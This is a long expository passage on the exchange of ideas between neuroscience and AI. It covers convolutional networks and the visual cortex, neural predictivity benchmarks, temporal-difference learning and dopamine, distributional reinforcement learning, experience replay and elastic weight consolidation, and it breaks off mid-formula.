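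Backpropagation needs only a small change to train a shared filter. The program computes the slope for each position as if the weights there were separate, then adds the slopes. Each image provides evidence about each weight from 1,024 positions instead of one, so the network needs far fewer examples.

At AT&T Bell Laboratories, Le Cun (now spelled LeCun), Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, applied this to zip codes from the US mail. A network with too many free weights will fit its training examples and fail on new ones, so they built what they knew about shapes into the wiring. A feature detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts, so they shared its weights. Once the network has found a feature, its exact position matters less, so they followed each feature layer with one that averaged small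 groups of units. Combining neighbouring units in this way, by averaging or another method, is now called pooling.

The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. The four maps in its first layer, with 576 units each, accounted for 59,904 of the connections and 104 of the weights. The network trained for about three days on fewer than 10,000 digits and misclassified 3.4% of new ones. When it rejected 9% of the handwritten digits as doubtful, its error on the rest fell to 1%, though the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the test digits.

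Le Cun and colleagues credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. They described their alternating layers as reminiscent of the neocognitron, with the "notable difference" that they used backpropagation for training. They did not cite Hubel and Wiesel in that paper, though LeCun later traced the alternation to simple and complex cells by way of Fukushima.

AlexNet, which convinced most computer vision researchers in 2012 that convolutional networks worked, followed the same plan on a far larger scale. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017, a reprint of the 2012 paper). It had 60 million weights and 650,000 units, in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs, splitting it across two graphics cards because one had too little memory. For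 17% of test images, its top five predictions did not include the right category, a far lower error rate than that of earlier systems.

Krizhevsky and colleagues took AlexNet's convolutional design from LeCun's line of work but borrowed one new component from neuroscience. It lets strong responses from some filters damp the responses of others at the same position. They compared this to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, and found that it cut the error by a little over one percentage point. Two years later Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman tried the component in a deeper network, found no improvement and dropped it. Depth mattered more, since removing any one of AlexNet's middle convolutional layers raised its error by about two points.

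### How much came from the cortex

Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks, but he argues that the networks contradicted the biology from the start. Within one feature map, all the receptive fields are identical copies at different positions. The fields that Hubel and Wiesel mapped in 1959 varied in shape and symmetry, and their total width ranged from about 4° to 10°. The cells also differed in how they responded to movement and in which eye could activate them. Gershman considers this departure from the data very important in practice, because it lets the networks share weights and so learn far fewer of them.

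Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A convolutional layer contains many filters, 24 per layer in Fukushima's network, so cells at the same position can be quite different. Weight sharing requires only that the same set of filters recur at every position. This is similar to the 1962 paper's description, in which the cortex represents each small region of the visual field once for each orientation.

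The better evidence is that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze, so the set of filters is not the same everywhere. Gershman cites a 1974 paper by Hubel and Wiesel for this and points out that Fukushima did not mention it. But Hubel and Wiesel had already noted that fields are smaller near the centre in a 1962 paper, which Fukushima did cite. Fukushima himself raised another problem, that a synapse in one part of the cortex has no known way to copy changes in another. This resembles the weight transport problem with backpropagation.

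In the 32 by 32 example, restricting each unit to a small patch, as the cortex does, removes 99% of the weights. Sharing weights, which the cortex does not do, divides the rest by 1,024, and this factor grows with the size of the image. At AlexNet's input size of 224 by 224 pixels, a map of 3 by 3 filters would need 451,584 weights without sharing, instead of 9.

The 2018 comparison of learning rules by Bartunov and colleagues roughly tested how much filter sharing matters. They considered sharing biologically implausible, so they used a network with local but unshared filters, which had a 71% error rate when trained with backpropagation. A convolutional network, which shares its filters, had an error rate of about 64%. Sharing therefore helped, but the network without it still learned something.

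Local filters are not essential either. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, in which each patch can use information from all the others from the first layer. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them after training on about 300 million images. This suggests that the design taken from the cortex mainly makes up for a shortage of data, which made it a large advantage in 1989.

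Even so, neuroscience guided AI here. Fukushima took local filters, pooling and the hierarchy of features from Hubel and Wiesel, as he acknowledged, and LeCun's group kept all three ideas.

The case that neuroscience guided AI is weaker for the 1989 network taken alone. Its builders justified every constraint by reasoning about images, and some perceptrons already had local receptive fields in the early 1960s. Exact weight sharing did not come from recordings of neurons.

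### Predicting neurons with networks

In the 2010s AI began to influence neuroscience in turn. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues at MIT compared thousands of candidate networks with recordings from macaque monkeys. Electrodes recorded from the inferotemporal cortex and from V4, an area that feeds it, while the monkeys looked at pictures of objects in varying positions, sizes and poses against unrelated backgrounds. Networks that were better at recognising the objects were also better at predicting the neurons' responses. The researchers then tuned a network for recognition without using neural data. Its top layer explained about 49% of the explainable variance in inferotemporal responses, and the layer below it best matched V4.

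These figures measure neural predictivity, which is how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain responses. Researchers usually compute it in the following way. They show the same images to the animal and to the network. For each image they record a neuron's average response and the activity of all the units in one layer of the network, which they often compress to a smaller set of numbers z₁ to zₘ. They then use most of the images to find the weights that best fit the formula

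predicted response = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₘzₘ + c

Each neuron gets its own weights, but the network does not change. Researchers then predict each neuron's responses to the images they held back and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

A neuron does not respond identically each time the animal sees the same image, so even a perfect model would miss part of what the electrodes pick up. To estimate this noise, experimenters show each image many times, split the repeats into two halves and correlate the averages of the two halves across images. Suppose that correlation is 0.6. Each half contains only half the data, so a standard correction gives the reliability of the full average:

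2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75

About 75% of the variance in the recorded averages is therefore signal, which is the noise ceiling. If a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.5, they explain 0.5² = 25% of the total variance, a third of what any model could explain. Laboratories correct for noise in slightly different ways, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

In 2018 Martin Schrimpf, DiCarlo and colleagues turned this procedure into a public benchmark called Brain-Score. Anyone can submit a model, which the site scores on private data from neural recordings and behavioural experiments and ranks against the others. For the neural tests, the procedure picks the layer that best fits a training set of recordings and scores that layer on separate recordings.

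This explanation came after the fact, since engineers had built the networks to label photographs, but it was still very useful to neuroscientists. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) points out that in work by Yamins and colleagues, a network trained only to classify objects predicted neural activity better than one trained directly to do so. This suggested that the demands of recognising objects had shaped that part of the brain. Later networks that learned without labels also predicted neural activity well, which weakened this conclusion.

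Scientists have also used the networks to control neurons. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images that drove V4 neurons to fire faster than they had for any of the natural images in the experiment. For simpler systems, researchers can train a network directly on recordings instead of on photographs. Linsley and colleagues describe such networks that reproduce the responses of a salamander's retina and helped to explain how its cells anticipate motion.

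High predictivity does not show that a network works like a brain, because the linear fit can use whichever units happen to track a neuron and ignore the rest. This objection is also common in research on language. Gershman adds that in early visual areas, recent models predict responses only slightly better than an untrained network does and remain well below the noise ceiling.

### After 70% accuracy

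For several years, networks that were better at computer vision were also better models of the visual cortex. Schrimpf and colleagues noticed in 2018 that this relationship weakened once networks classified about 70% of ImageNet images correctly, and Linsley and colleagues argue that it has since reversed. On Brain-Score, models predicted inferotemporal neurons better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half the variance, and worse beyond that. The network from 2014 had already explained about half the variance in recordings from the same dataset, though the scoring was probably not identical.

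People submit models to Brain-Score under pseudonyms, and the details of their training are often unknown, so the ranking is not a controlled experiment. Linsley and colleagues therefore also tested several hundred networks from a public library, all tuned on ImageNet in a standard way. They measured neural predictivity with recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural scenes, and compared the networks with people on a version of ImageNet for which human accuracy was known. About 30% of the networks performed as well as people, and four did better. As accuracy increased, neural predictivity again rose and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small 2019 network that Google designed for phones.

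Among the less accurate networks, accuracy and the amount of training data helped explain which ones predicted neurons' responses well. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design choices the researchers examined, including size, training data and type of architecture, made a clear difference. Correlations tend to shrink in a group that varies less, so the lack of a clear difference is weaker evidence than the fall in scores.

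Their explanation is that the best networks now rely on parts of the image that people ignore. In an online game called ClickMe, players highlighted the regions of a photograph that they thought were most useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that matched best had trained on deliberately perturbed images and captured about half the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the maps much less closely, and some of them used backgrounds or even watermarks. Training networks to use the regions people use improved their match to neurons, which suggests that the architecture is not the obstacle.

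Other researchers agree that progress has slowed but disagree about whether it has reversed. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying their size, architecture and number of training images. In results they first released in 2024, the match to neurons levelled off as the networks grew, while the match to human behaviour kept improving. Their design makes it easier to isolate the effect of scale than comparing networks in the public library, which differ in many other ways. So a plateau seems better supported than a general decline, at least for networks trained on the same task in the same way.

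Joséphine Raugel and colleagues at Meta found a more favourable trend in 2025. They trained a family of vision transformers without labels and compared them with human brain recordings from fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Larger models, longer training and training on images closer to what people normally see all made the models more similar to the brain. These results may differ from the monkey results because a model can match an fMRI voxel without matching any single cell.

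The finding about images fits Linsley and colleagues' recommendation to train networks on something closer to an animal's visual experience, such as continuous scenes that the network can move through, instead of ever larger collections of internet photographs. They conclude that vision scientists should stop expecting better models as a by-product of commercial AI and choose their own training goals. Yamins and Schrimpf, whose work established the earlier trend, helped edit the paper.

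## Reinforcement learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning began with experiments on animal behavior. Neuroscientists later recorded from the brain and noticed that cells releasing dopamine seemed to signal the same quantity that the main learning algorithm computes. That match is probably the best-known success of the exchange between the two fields. Since 2022, one group of neuroscientists has argued that it holds only in the kinds of experiment people had happened to run.

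### Learning from surprise

Ivan Pavlov showed that when a neutral cue regularly comes before food, an animal starts to respond to the cue itself, for example by salivating. Psychologists call this conditioning. Edward Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes and proposed that animals repeat actions with pleasant results and drop those with unpleasant ones.

Two experiments in the late 1960s showed that, contrary to what psychologists had long assumed, animals do not learn to associate a cue with an outcome just because the two occur close together. Robert Rescorla gave rats electric shocks at the same rate whether or not a cue was present, and the rats did not learn to fear the cue, even though shocks often coincided with it. Leon Kamin trained rats on one cue until they had nothing more to learn about it, then added a second cue alongside the first. The rats learned very little about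 the second. Kamin called this blocking, and it suggests that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them.

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule:

change in V = k · (λ − total V)

V is the strength of the association between one cue and the outcome, and total V is the sum for all the cues present. λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support, and k is a constant that is larger for more noticeable cues and stronger outcomes. The term in brackets is a prediction error. Suppose a tone has reached a V of 1 with a food reward whose λ is also 1. If a light now appears with the tone, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the light gains no strength. If the experimenter doubles the food so that λ is 2, the error is 1 and both cues gain strength. Experimenters found that changing the outcome does restore learning. The rule also explains Rescorla's results with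 shocks, if the cage counts as a cue that is always present and soon predicts the shocks by itself.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes limits that the rule had from the start. The rule updates once per trial and has no variable for time, so it cannot represent a delay between cue and reward. It also fails to explain why animals learn more slowly about a cue they have already met many times without consequence.

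### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed the first limit in the 1980s. Their method, temporal-difference or TD learning, divides time into steps and puts the learner in some state at each step, such as "the cue has just appeared". Every state has a value V, which estimates all the reward still to come from there. Rewards further away count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. After each step the learner computes an error,

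δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

and corrects its estimate,

new V(current) = V(current) + αδ

where r is the reward it has just received and α is the learning rate. The reward plus the value of the next state is a slightly better-informed estimate of what the current state was worth, and δ is the gap between that estimate and the old one.

On the last step of a trial no state follows, so δ is r − V(current), which is the Rescorla–Wagner error for a single cue. Sutton and Barto added the term γV(next), which lets the learner correct itself at every step without waiting for the outcome. The same term explains second-order conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a tone that has only ever preceded a light. No food arrives when the light follows the tone, but V(next) is positive because the light already predicts food, so the tone gains value.

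Take a trial with a cue, a delay and a reward of 1, and let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. V(cue) and V(delay) start at 0. The wait between trials keeps a value of 0, since nothing shows when the next cue will come. Each trial then produces three errors:

- when the cue appears, V(cue) − 0
- when the delay begins, V(delay) − V(cue)
- when the reward arrives, 1 − V(delay)

On the first trial only the reward is surprising. Its error of 1 raises V(delay) to 0.5. On the second trial the step from cue to delay gives an error of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises V(cue) to 0.25. The reward's error is now 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(delay) rises to 0.75. Continuing in the same way gives these errors:

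| Trial | Cue appears | Delay begins | Reward arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The errors on each trial add up to 1 (apart from rounding), so learning moves the error without eliminating it. The error ends up at the cue, the first event that carries information about the reward. If the reward doesn't come on the eleventh trial, the error at that moment is 0 − 0.999, or about −1, and V(delay) falls to about 0.5.

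Programs used TD learning to play backgammon and chess at a high level, and in 2015 DeepMind combined it with a deep network and a replay memory to play Atari video games. In such programs, the network estimates the values, and backpropagation changes its weights to reduce the prediction error δ.

### How much came from animals

Gershman accepts that studies of animal learning inspired TD learning, but only "in a fairly weak sense". He compares two publications by Sutton and Barto on conditioning, a 1981 paper and a 1990 book chapter. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used the TD algorithm, which Sutton had set out in general form in 1988. Gershman argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. Sutton and Barto had a good model of the animals only after they had worked out, between the two publications,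 what problem a learner of this kind has to solve.

This shows that the experiments did not supply the finished algorithm, but not that Sutton and Barto would have found it without them, and the formula still contains Rescorla and Wagner's error. Better support for Gershman comes from Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of positions a few moves later. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto credit Samuel with the first method to use temporal-difference ideas and say that he made no reference to animal learning. So an engineer could reach the algorithm's central idea by working on a game-playing program.

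By the definition used for the earlier cases, research on animals guided TD learning. The research came first, TD learning's developers knew it well, and the method depends on learning from prediction errors. But this was psychology research. Sutton and Barto kept up with neuroscience, including Eric Kandel's studies of how repeated stimulation weakens a reflex, and they considered whether neurons could carry out their rules. The dopamine recordings that made the subject famous among neuroscientists did not yet exist in a form they could have used.

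### Three results from one formula

Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain, many of them in the ventral tegmental area, and send long fibres to other parts of the brain. One important target is the striatum, a structure below the cortex involved in learning from reward. Wolfram Schultz had been recording from these neurons in monkeys since the 1980s. In 1997 he and two theorists, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, published *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, which compared the recordings with TD errors.

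In one of the tasks, a monkey had to reach for a lever when a light came on to get a drop of juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at about the time the juice would have come. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55 and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved this way.

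These are the first row of the table, the last row and the missing reward on the eleventh trial. The fit was striking because one short formula, which engineers were already using, gave all three results. The dip is the most impressive, since the monkey sees, hears and tastes nothing at that moment. A neuron can pause then only if it receives a signal about when the reward was due.

The recordings were not made to look for TD errors. In 1994 Jacques Mirenowicz and Schultz had already reported that the neurons are excited mainly by unpredictable rewards. The theory supplied an exact quantity to compare with the firing and a reason a brain would need such a signal.

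The formula also helped researchers interpret puzzling findings. In some experiments with uncertain rewards, dopamine firing climbed slowly towards the time when the reward might come, which the experimenters took as a separate signal for uncertainty. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, offered a simpler explanation. Dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that they can signal a good surprise with a large rise but a bad one only with a small drop. Good and bad surprises therefore don't cancel out, and averaging over many trials produces an apparent ramp.

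A match between dopamine firing and a formula is only a correlation, so the best evidence that the firing causes learning comes from experiments that create that signal artificially. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a version of Kamin's blocking experiment. The rats already expected the reward from one cue, so they should have learned nothing about a second cue added to it. They did learn about it when the researchers activated their dopamine neurons at the time of the reward.

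Dudhabhate and Costa write that the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors is among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also list many exceptions. Dopamine neurons that project to different places behave differently, and the match is clearest in those that reach the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. Some dopamine neurons respond when the kind of reward changes but its value stays the same. Dopamine also supports learning about links between events when no reward is involved. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the TD account considerably or to abandon it.

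### Predicting a range of rewards

After the 1997 paper, machine learning gave neuroscientists another idea about dopamine. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind published a method called distributional reinforcement learning. It estimates how likely each possible total of future rewards is, whereas an ordinary TD learner estimates only the average. Across 57 Atari games, their program's median score was 178%, compared with 79% for DeepMind's 2015 program, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. Their program still chose the action with the highest average, so the extra information helped mainly by giving the network more to learn from.

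A later version of the method uses many simple predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal chances. A predictor that moves equally far for both kinds of surprise settles at 5. One that moves three times as far for good surprises settles at 7.5, where upward and downward adjustments balance because 3 × (10 − 7.5) equals 7.5 − 0. One with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. If the reward is always 5, all three settle at 5. The spread of the predictions therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though the average reward is the same.

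This suggested a test. In the classical account, all dopamine neurons signal the same error, so apart from noise they should all switch from a dip to a burst at the same reward size. If the brain uses distributional learning, a reward of 6 would cause a dip in an optimistic neuron with a prediction of 7.5 and a burst in a pessimistic one with a prediction of 2.5.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) checked this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, using recordings of single neurons from the ventral tegmental area of mice, a few dozen in each of two tasks. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. In the other, different odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Neurons differed in the reward size at which their firing switched from a dip to a burst. Given the 50%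 odour, some responded almost as they did to the 90% odour and others almost as they did to the 10% odour.

Neurons could differ in this way for ordinary reasons, such as some being more excitable. The more specific prediction was that optimistic neurons should also react more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, and Dabney and colleagues found this correlation. They could also use the neurons' responses alone to roughly reconstruct which rewards the mice had been receiving. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* points out that these results do not explain what causes the differences, and suggests that each neuron may adjust its responses to the range of recent rewards in a slightly different way.

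Other groups have since found related patterns. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that the theory explains the responses of single neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys better than the classical account does. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* first describes the computational advantages of using many discount factors at once, then reports that mouse dopamine neurons differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. The neurons' discount factors were correlated across two tasks, so a discount factor seems to be a property of the cell.

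The order of events is unusually clear here. The method came from engineering, and some of the people who built it then looked for it in the brain. The recordings had not prompted the method, so this is explanation after the fact and, if the result holds up, also a good candidate for convergence. Hassabis, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, had argued for this kind of validation three years earlier.

### Working backwards from the reward

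TD learning works forwards, predicting what will follow a cue. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals mostly learn backwards, searching their memory after an important event for what came before it. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco developed the model and called it ANCCR, for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

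The model stores how often a cue precedes the reward, P(cue | reward), and updates it only when a reward arrives. To predict the future, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If every reward follows a tone but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, P(cue | reward) is 1 and rewards are a tenth as common as tones, so the predicted chance of a reward after a tone is 1 × 0.1 = 10%. The model also subtracts how often the cue would precede a reward by chance. In this account, dopamine signals whether an event is important enough that the animal should learn its causes.

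The two theories make the same predictions for most classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which the predictions differ, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, one every 12 seconds on average. According to the TD account, the first drop is the most surprising, so the dopamine response should shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it grew in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

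In another test, the researchers permanently lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the cue hardly changed, whereas TD learning predicts a smaller response because the reward is further away. The researchers also looked for the gradual shift of the error from reward to cue shown in the table. They did not find it, although Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had reported one in mice earlier that year.

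A TD model's predictions depend on how it divides time into states, and nobody knows how a mouse does that. Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that they could therefore reject the usual assumptions about states but not every possible one. They thought the freedom to choose other assumptions made the TD account impossible to falsify as it stood.

### The defence, and the spacing of rewards

Uchida's group, working with Gershman, studied the question of states in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025). They trained 30 mice with an odour, A, that led to water 75% of the time. For one group they then added free water between these trials. A second group got the same extra water, but a new odour always came before it. Odour A still predicted water as well as before in both groups, and both had the same overall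 rate of reward. Yet the first group licked much less in response to odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. In the second group, licking did not change and the dopamine response fell much less.

ANCCR depends on overall rates, so it predicts about the same fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none reproduced the results. A TD model could reproduce them, but only without the assumption in the worked example above that waiting between trials has no value. In TD, the response to a cue is the jump in value when the cue appears. Free water makes waiting more valuable, so the jump is smaller. When an odour announces the extra water, waiting is less valuable, because no reward can come without a warning.

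The best model had two waiting states, one for just after a trial and one for when the next trial seems close. The researchers chose these states by hand after other versions had failed, the kind of freedom Jeong and colleagues had objected to. So Qian and colleagues also trained small recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, using only the odours, the water and the TD error. The networks reproduced the dopamine results and developed similar states on their own. An accompanying commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), judged that the experiment reaffirmed the TD account against its recent challengers.

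Namboodiri's group in San Francisco has since produced new evidence for ANCCR. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), mice learned that two tones each led to sugar half the time. Some mice then heard the first tone repeatedly without sugar until they stopped responding. When the sugar came back, they relearned within a few trials, so the old memory had survived. For other mice, the researchers mixed these unrewarded trials with rewarded trials of the second tone. These mice relearned as slowly as they had first learned, and 40% never relearned.

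ANCCR predicts this because it weakens the memory of a cue only when rewards arrive without that cue. The effect appeared even when the rewarded trials came days after the mice had stopped responding to the first tone. Models in which animals store a separate memory for each situation they think they are in do not predict that. Suppressing dopamine activity when the rewards arrived preserved the memory.

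The group's most surprising result is that mice learned from fewer rewards when the rewards were further apart, in about the same total time. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group had about a minute between trials and the other about ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, and the second needed 8.8. Both groups therefore trained for about an hour and a half, and nine out of ten of the first group's pairings seemed to add nothing. Groups with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds took about as long, and the dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern.

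Mice that got only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned no faster per trial than those that got fifty. This suggests that the widely spaced group's advantage did not come from having fewer trials per day, which could have kept the mice thirstier or given them more nights to consolidate what they had learned. Another group heard the tone every minute but received sugar only half the time, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as mice that were always rewarded. Learning therefore seems to depend on the time between rewards rather than the time between cues. The rule failed at the longest spacing, an hour between trials, where the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

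ANCCR offers a reason for the learning rate to grow with the time between rewards. The two parts of its Bayes' formula make sense together only if the learner estimates them over the same stretch of the past. The model updates one part continuously and the other only at rewards, so when rewards are rare, each reward has to change the second estimate more. In TD learning, the learning rate α is a free parameter, and nothing in the theory makes it grow with the time between rewards.

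Burke and colleagues tried adding that growth by hand, an approach they call ad hoc. The resulting model fits the mice's behaviour nearly as well as ANCCR (352.7 against 347.2 on a standard measure where lower is better, with ordinary TD learning at 445.5). But it needed more total training time at longer spacings, and it did not reproduce the size of the dopamine response. The behaviour is therefore strong evidence against a fixed learning rate but only weak evidence against prediction errors. Qian and colleagues had already conceded that ANCCR adjusts to the timescale of a task, unlike TD models with fixed settings, and suggested that TD models might do better with the same flexibility.

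TD learning works in machines whichever side is right. But if ANCCR is right, dopamine is no longer good evidence that evolution and engineering produced the same algorithm.

The defenders' latest evidence comes from Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, in which Uchida's group looked for the cells that compute the error. The researchers replaced the water reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres, so that mice learned to associate an odour with the dopamine signal alone. As the mice learned, neurons in the striatum called D1 medium spiny neurons responded more strongly to the odour. When the researchers stimulated these neurons, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet. Mesa (2026) describes the work for The Transmitter in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*.

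A burst followed by a delayed pause roughly subtracts the previous signal from the present one, as γV(next) − V(current) requires. The same response appeared in mice that had not yet learned anything, so the subtraction seems to be part of the circuit from the start. Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, told Mesa that it was "a really beautiful study". Costa, the review's co-author, noted that the researchers had measured the mice's facial expressions but had not shown that the stimulation changes their choices. Namboodiri said that the findings do not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also needs to compare the present state with the previous one.

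## Memory replay and grid cells

Two well-known cases linking neuroscience and AI involve the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area that supplies much of its input. In the first, DeepMind described a training method called experience replay as inspired by the brain, although a computer scientist had published it before the best-known brain recordings of replay. In the second, artificial networks seemed to develop their own version of grid cells, an unusual type of brain cell, but researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the networks' designers had built them in.

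### Experience replay

In a 1992 paper, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents to find food and avoid enemies. An ordinary learner adjusts its weights once after each step and then discards the step. Lin thought this was wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others, such as getting hurt, are harmful. Lin instead had the agents store their experiences and learn from them repeatedly, a method Lin called experience replay.

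Two years later Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published simultaneous recordings of many place cells in rats. Cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again in the sleep that followed. Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson had found a hint of this in 1989, when they reported that place cells active during waking fired more in later sleep, but the 1994 recordings made replay a major topic in neuroscience.

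In 1995 James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems. In their account, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the cortex learns slowly. The hippocampus replays its memories to the cortex, mixed with other experience, so that the cortex can absorb them without losing what it has already learned.

McClelland and colleagues based much of their argument for a leading theory of memory in the brain on artificial networks, including the ways they fail. Researchers had found in the late 1980s that a network trained with backpropagation on one task and then on another can lose most of what it learned on the first, a problem now called catastrophic forgetting. McClelland and colleagues taught a network facts about living things and then introduced the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin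 alone, it learned quickly, but this damaged its knowledge of other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the old facts, it learned more slowly and kept its earlier knowledge.

The first version of DeepMind's Atari program, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), already used replay. In the better-known 2015 paper in *Nature*, the program's builders called replay "biologically inspired" and cited both Lin and the 1995 theory. In 2017 Hassabis, who had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, wrote with colleagues that theories about the brain's memory systems had directly inspired the replay method. They knew the neuroscience, and it may well have persuaded them to revive the method. But Lin had published it before the 1994 recordings, so those recordings cannot be its source.

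### How a replay buffer works

The program keeps a list, the replay buffer, of what happened at each step. Each record has four parts: the screen s, the action a, the reward r and the next screen s′. According to *Deep In-GPU Experience Replay* (2018), the Atari program's buffer held a million records. While it plays, the program draws a small batch of them at random. For each record it computes

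δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the future reward after taking action a, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. This is the temporal-difference error again, with values attached to actions, and training shrinks it in the same way.

Random draws help because consecutive screens of a game are almost identical. A network that trains on them in order gets many similar corrections in a row, and these can overwrite what it has learned about other parts of the game. The network's moves also affect which screens it trains on next. If it currently favors moving left, most of those screens will show the left side of the game, which skews its training further. A random sample from a long history mixes old and new situations, and the program can learn from each one several times.

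In the 2015 paper, DeepMind's program averaged about 317 points on the game Breakout with replay and about 10 without it, when everything else stayed the same. That program needed replay, but there are other ways to give a network the varied data it needs. In 2016 a DeepMind group successfully trained a network with no replay buffer by running many copies of an agent in parallel, each in a different part of the game.

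The brain selects what to replay very differently from the Atari program, which drew single steps independently and with equal probability. Rats replay whole sequences of places, compressing a run of several seconds into a fraction of a second. Replay occurs during pauses as well as in sleep, happens more often after rewards, and sometimes follows routes the rat has never taken.

Some of these features would help a machine too. In the previous section's example of temporal-difference learning, information about a reward moved back one step per trial. If a learner replays the steps in reverse order, that information can reach the first step in a single pass. Lin recommended this in 1992, and David Foster and Wilson reported reverse replay in awake rats in 2006. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), researchers at DeepMind sampled records more often if their last error δ was large, which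 beat uniform sampling on 41 of 49 Atari games. They mentioned evidence that rodents also favour surprising experiences, but the idea has an older source in planning algorithms that update the most affected states first. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw applied this thinking to the brain, proposing that the hippocampus replays whichever memories would most improve the animal's later choices. Their model reproduced both forward and reverse replay.

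### Elastic weight consolidation

A second approach to catastrophic forgetting more plausibly came from the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow stronger and stay that way for months, even if it learns other things. Neuroscientists call this stabilising process synaptic consolidation. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind imitated it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After a network has learned a task, EWC makes the weights that matter most for that task harder to change.

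*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the quantity that the network then minimises while it learns task B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

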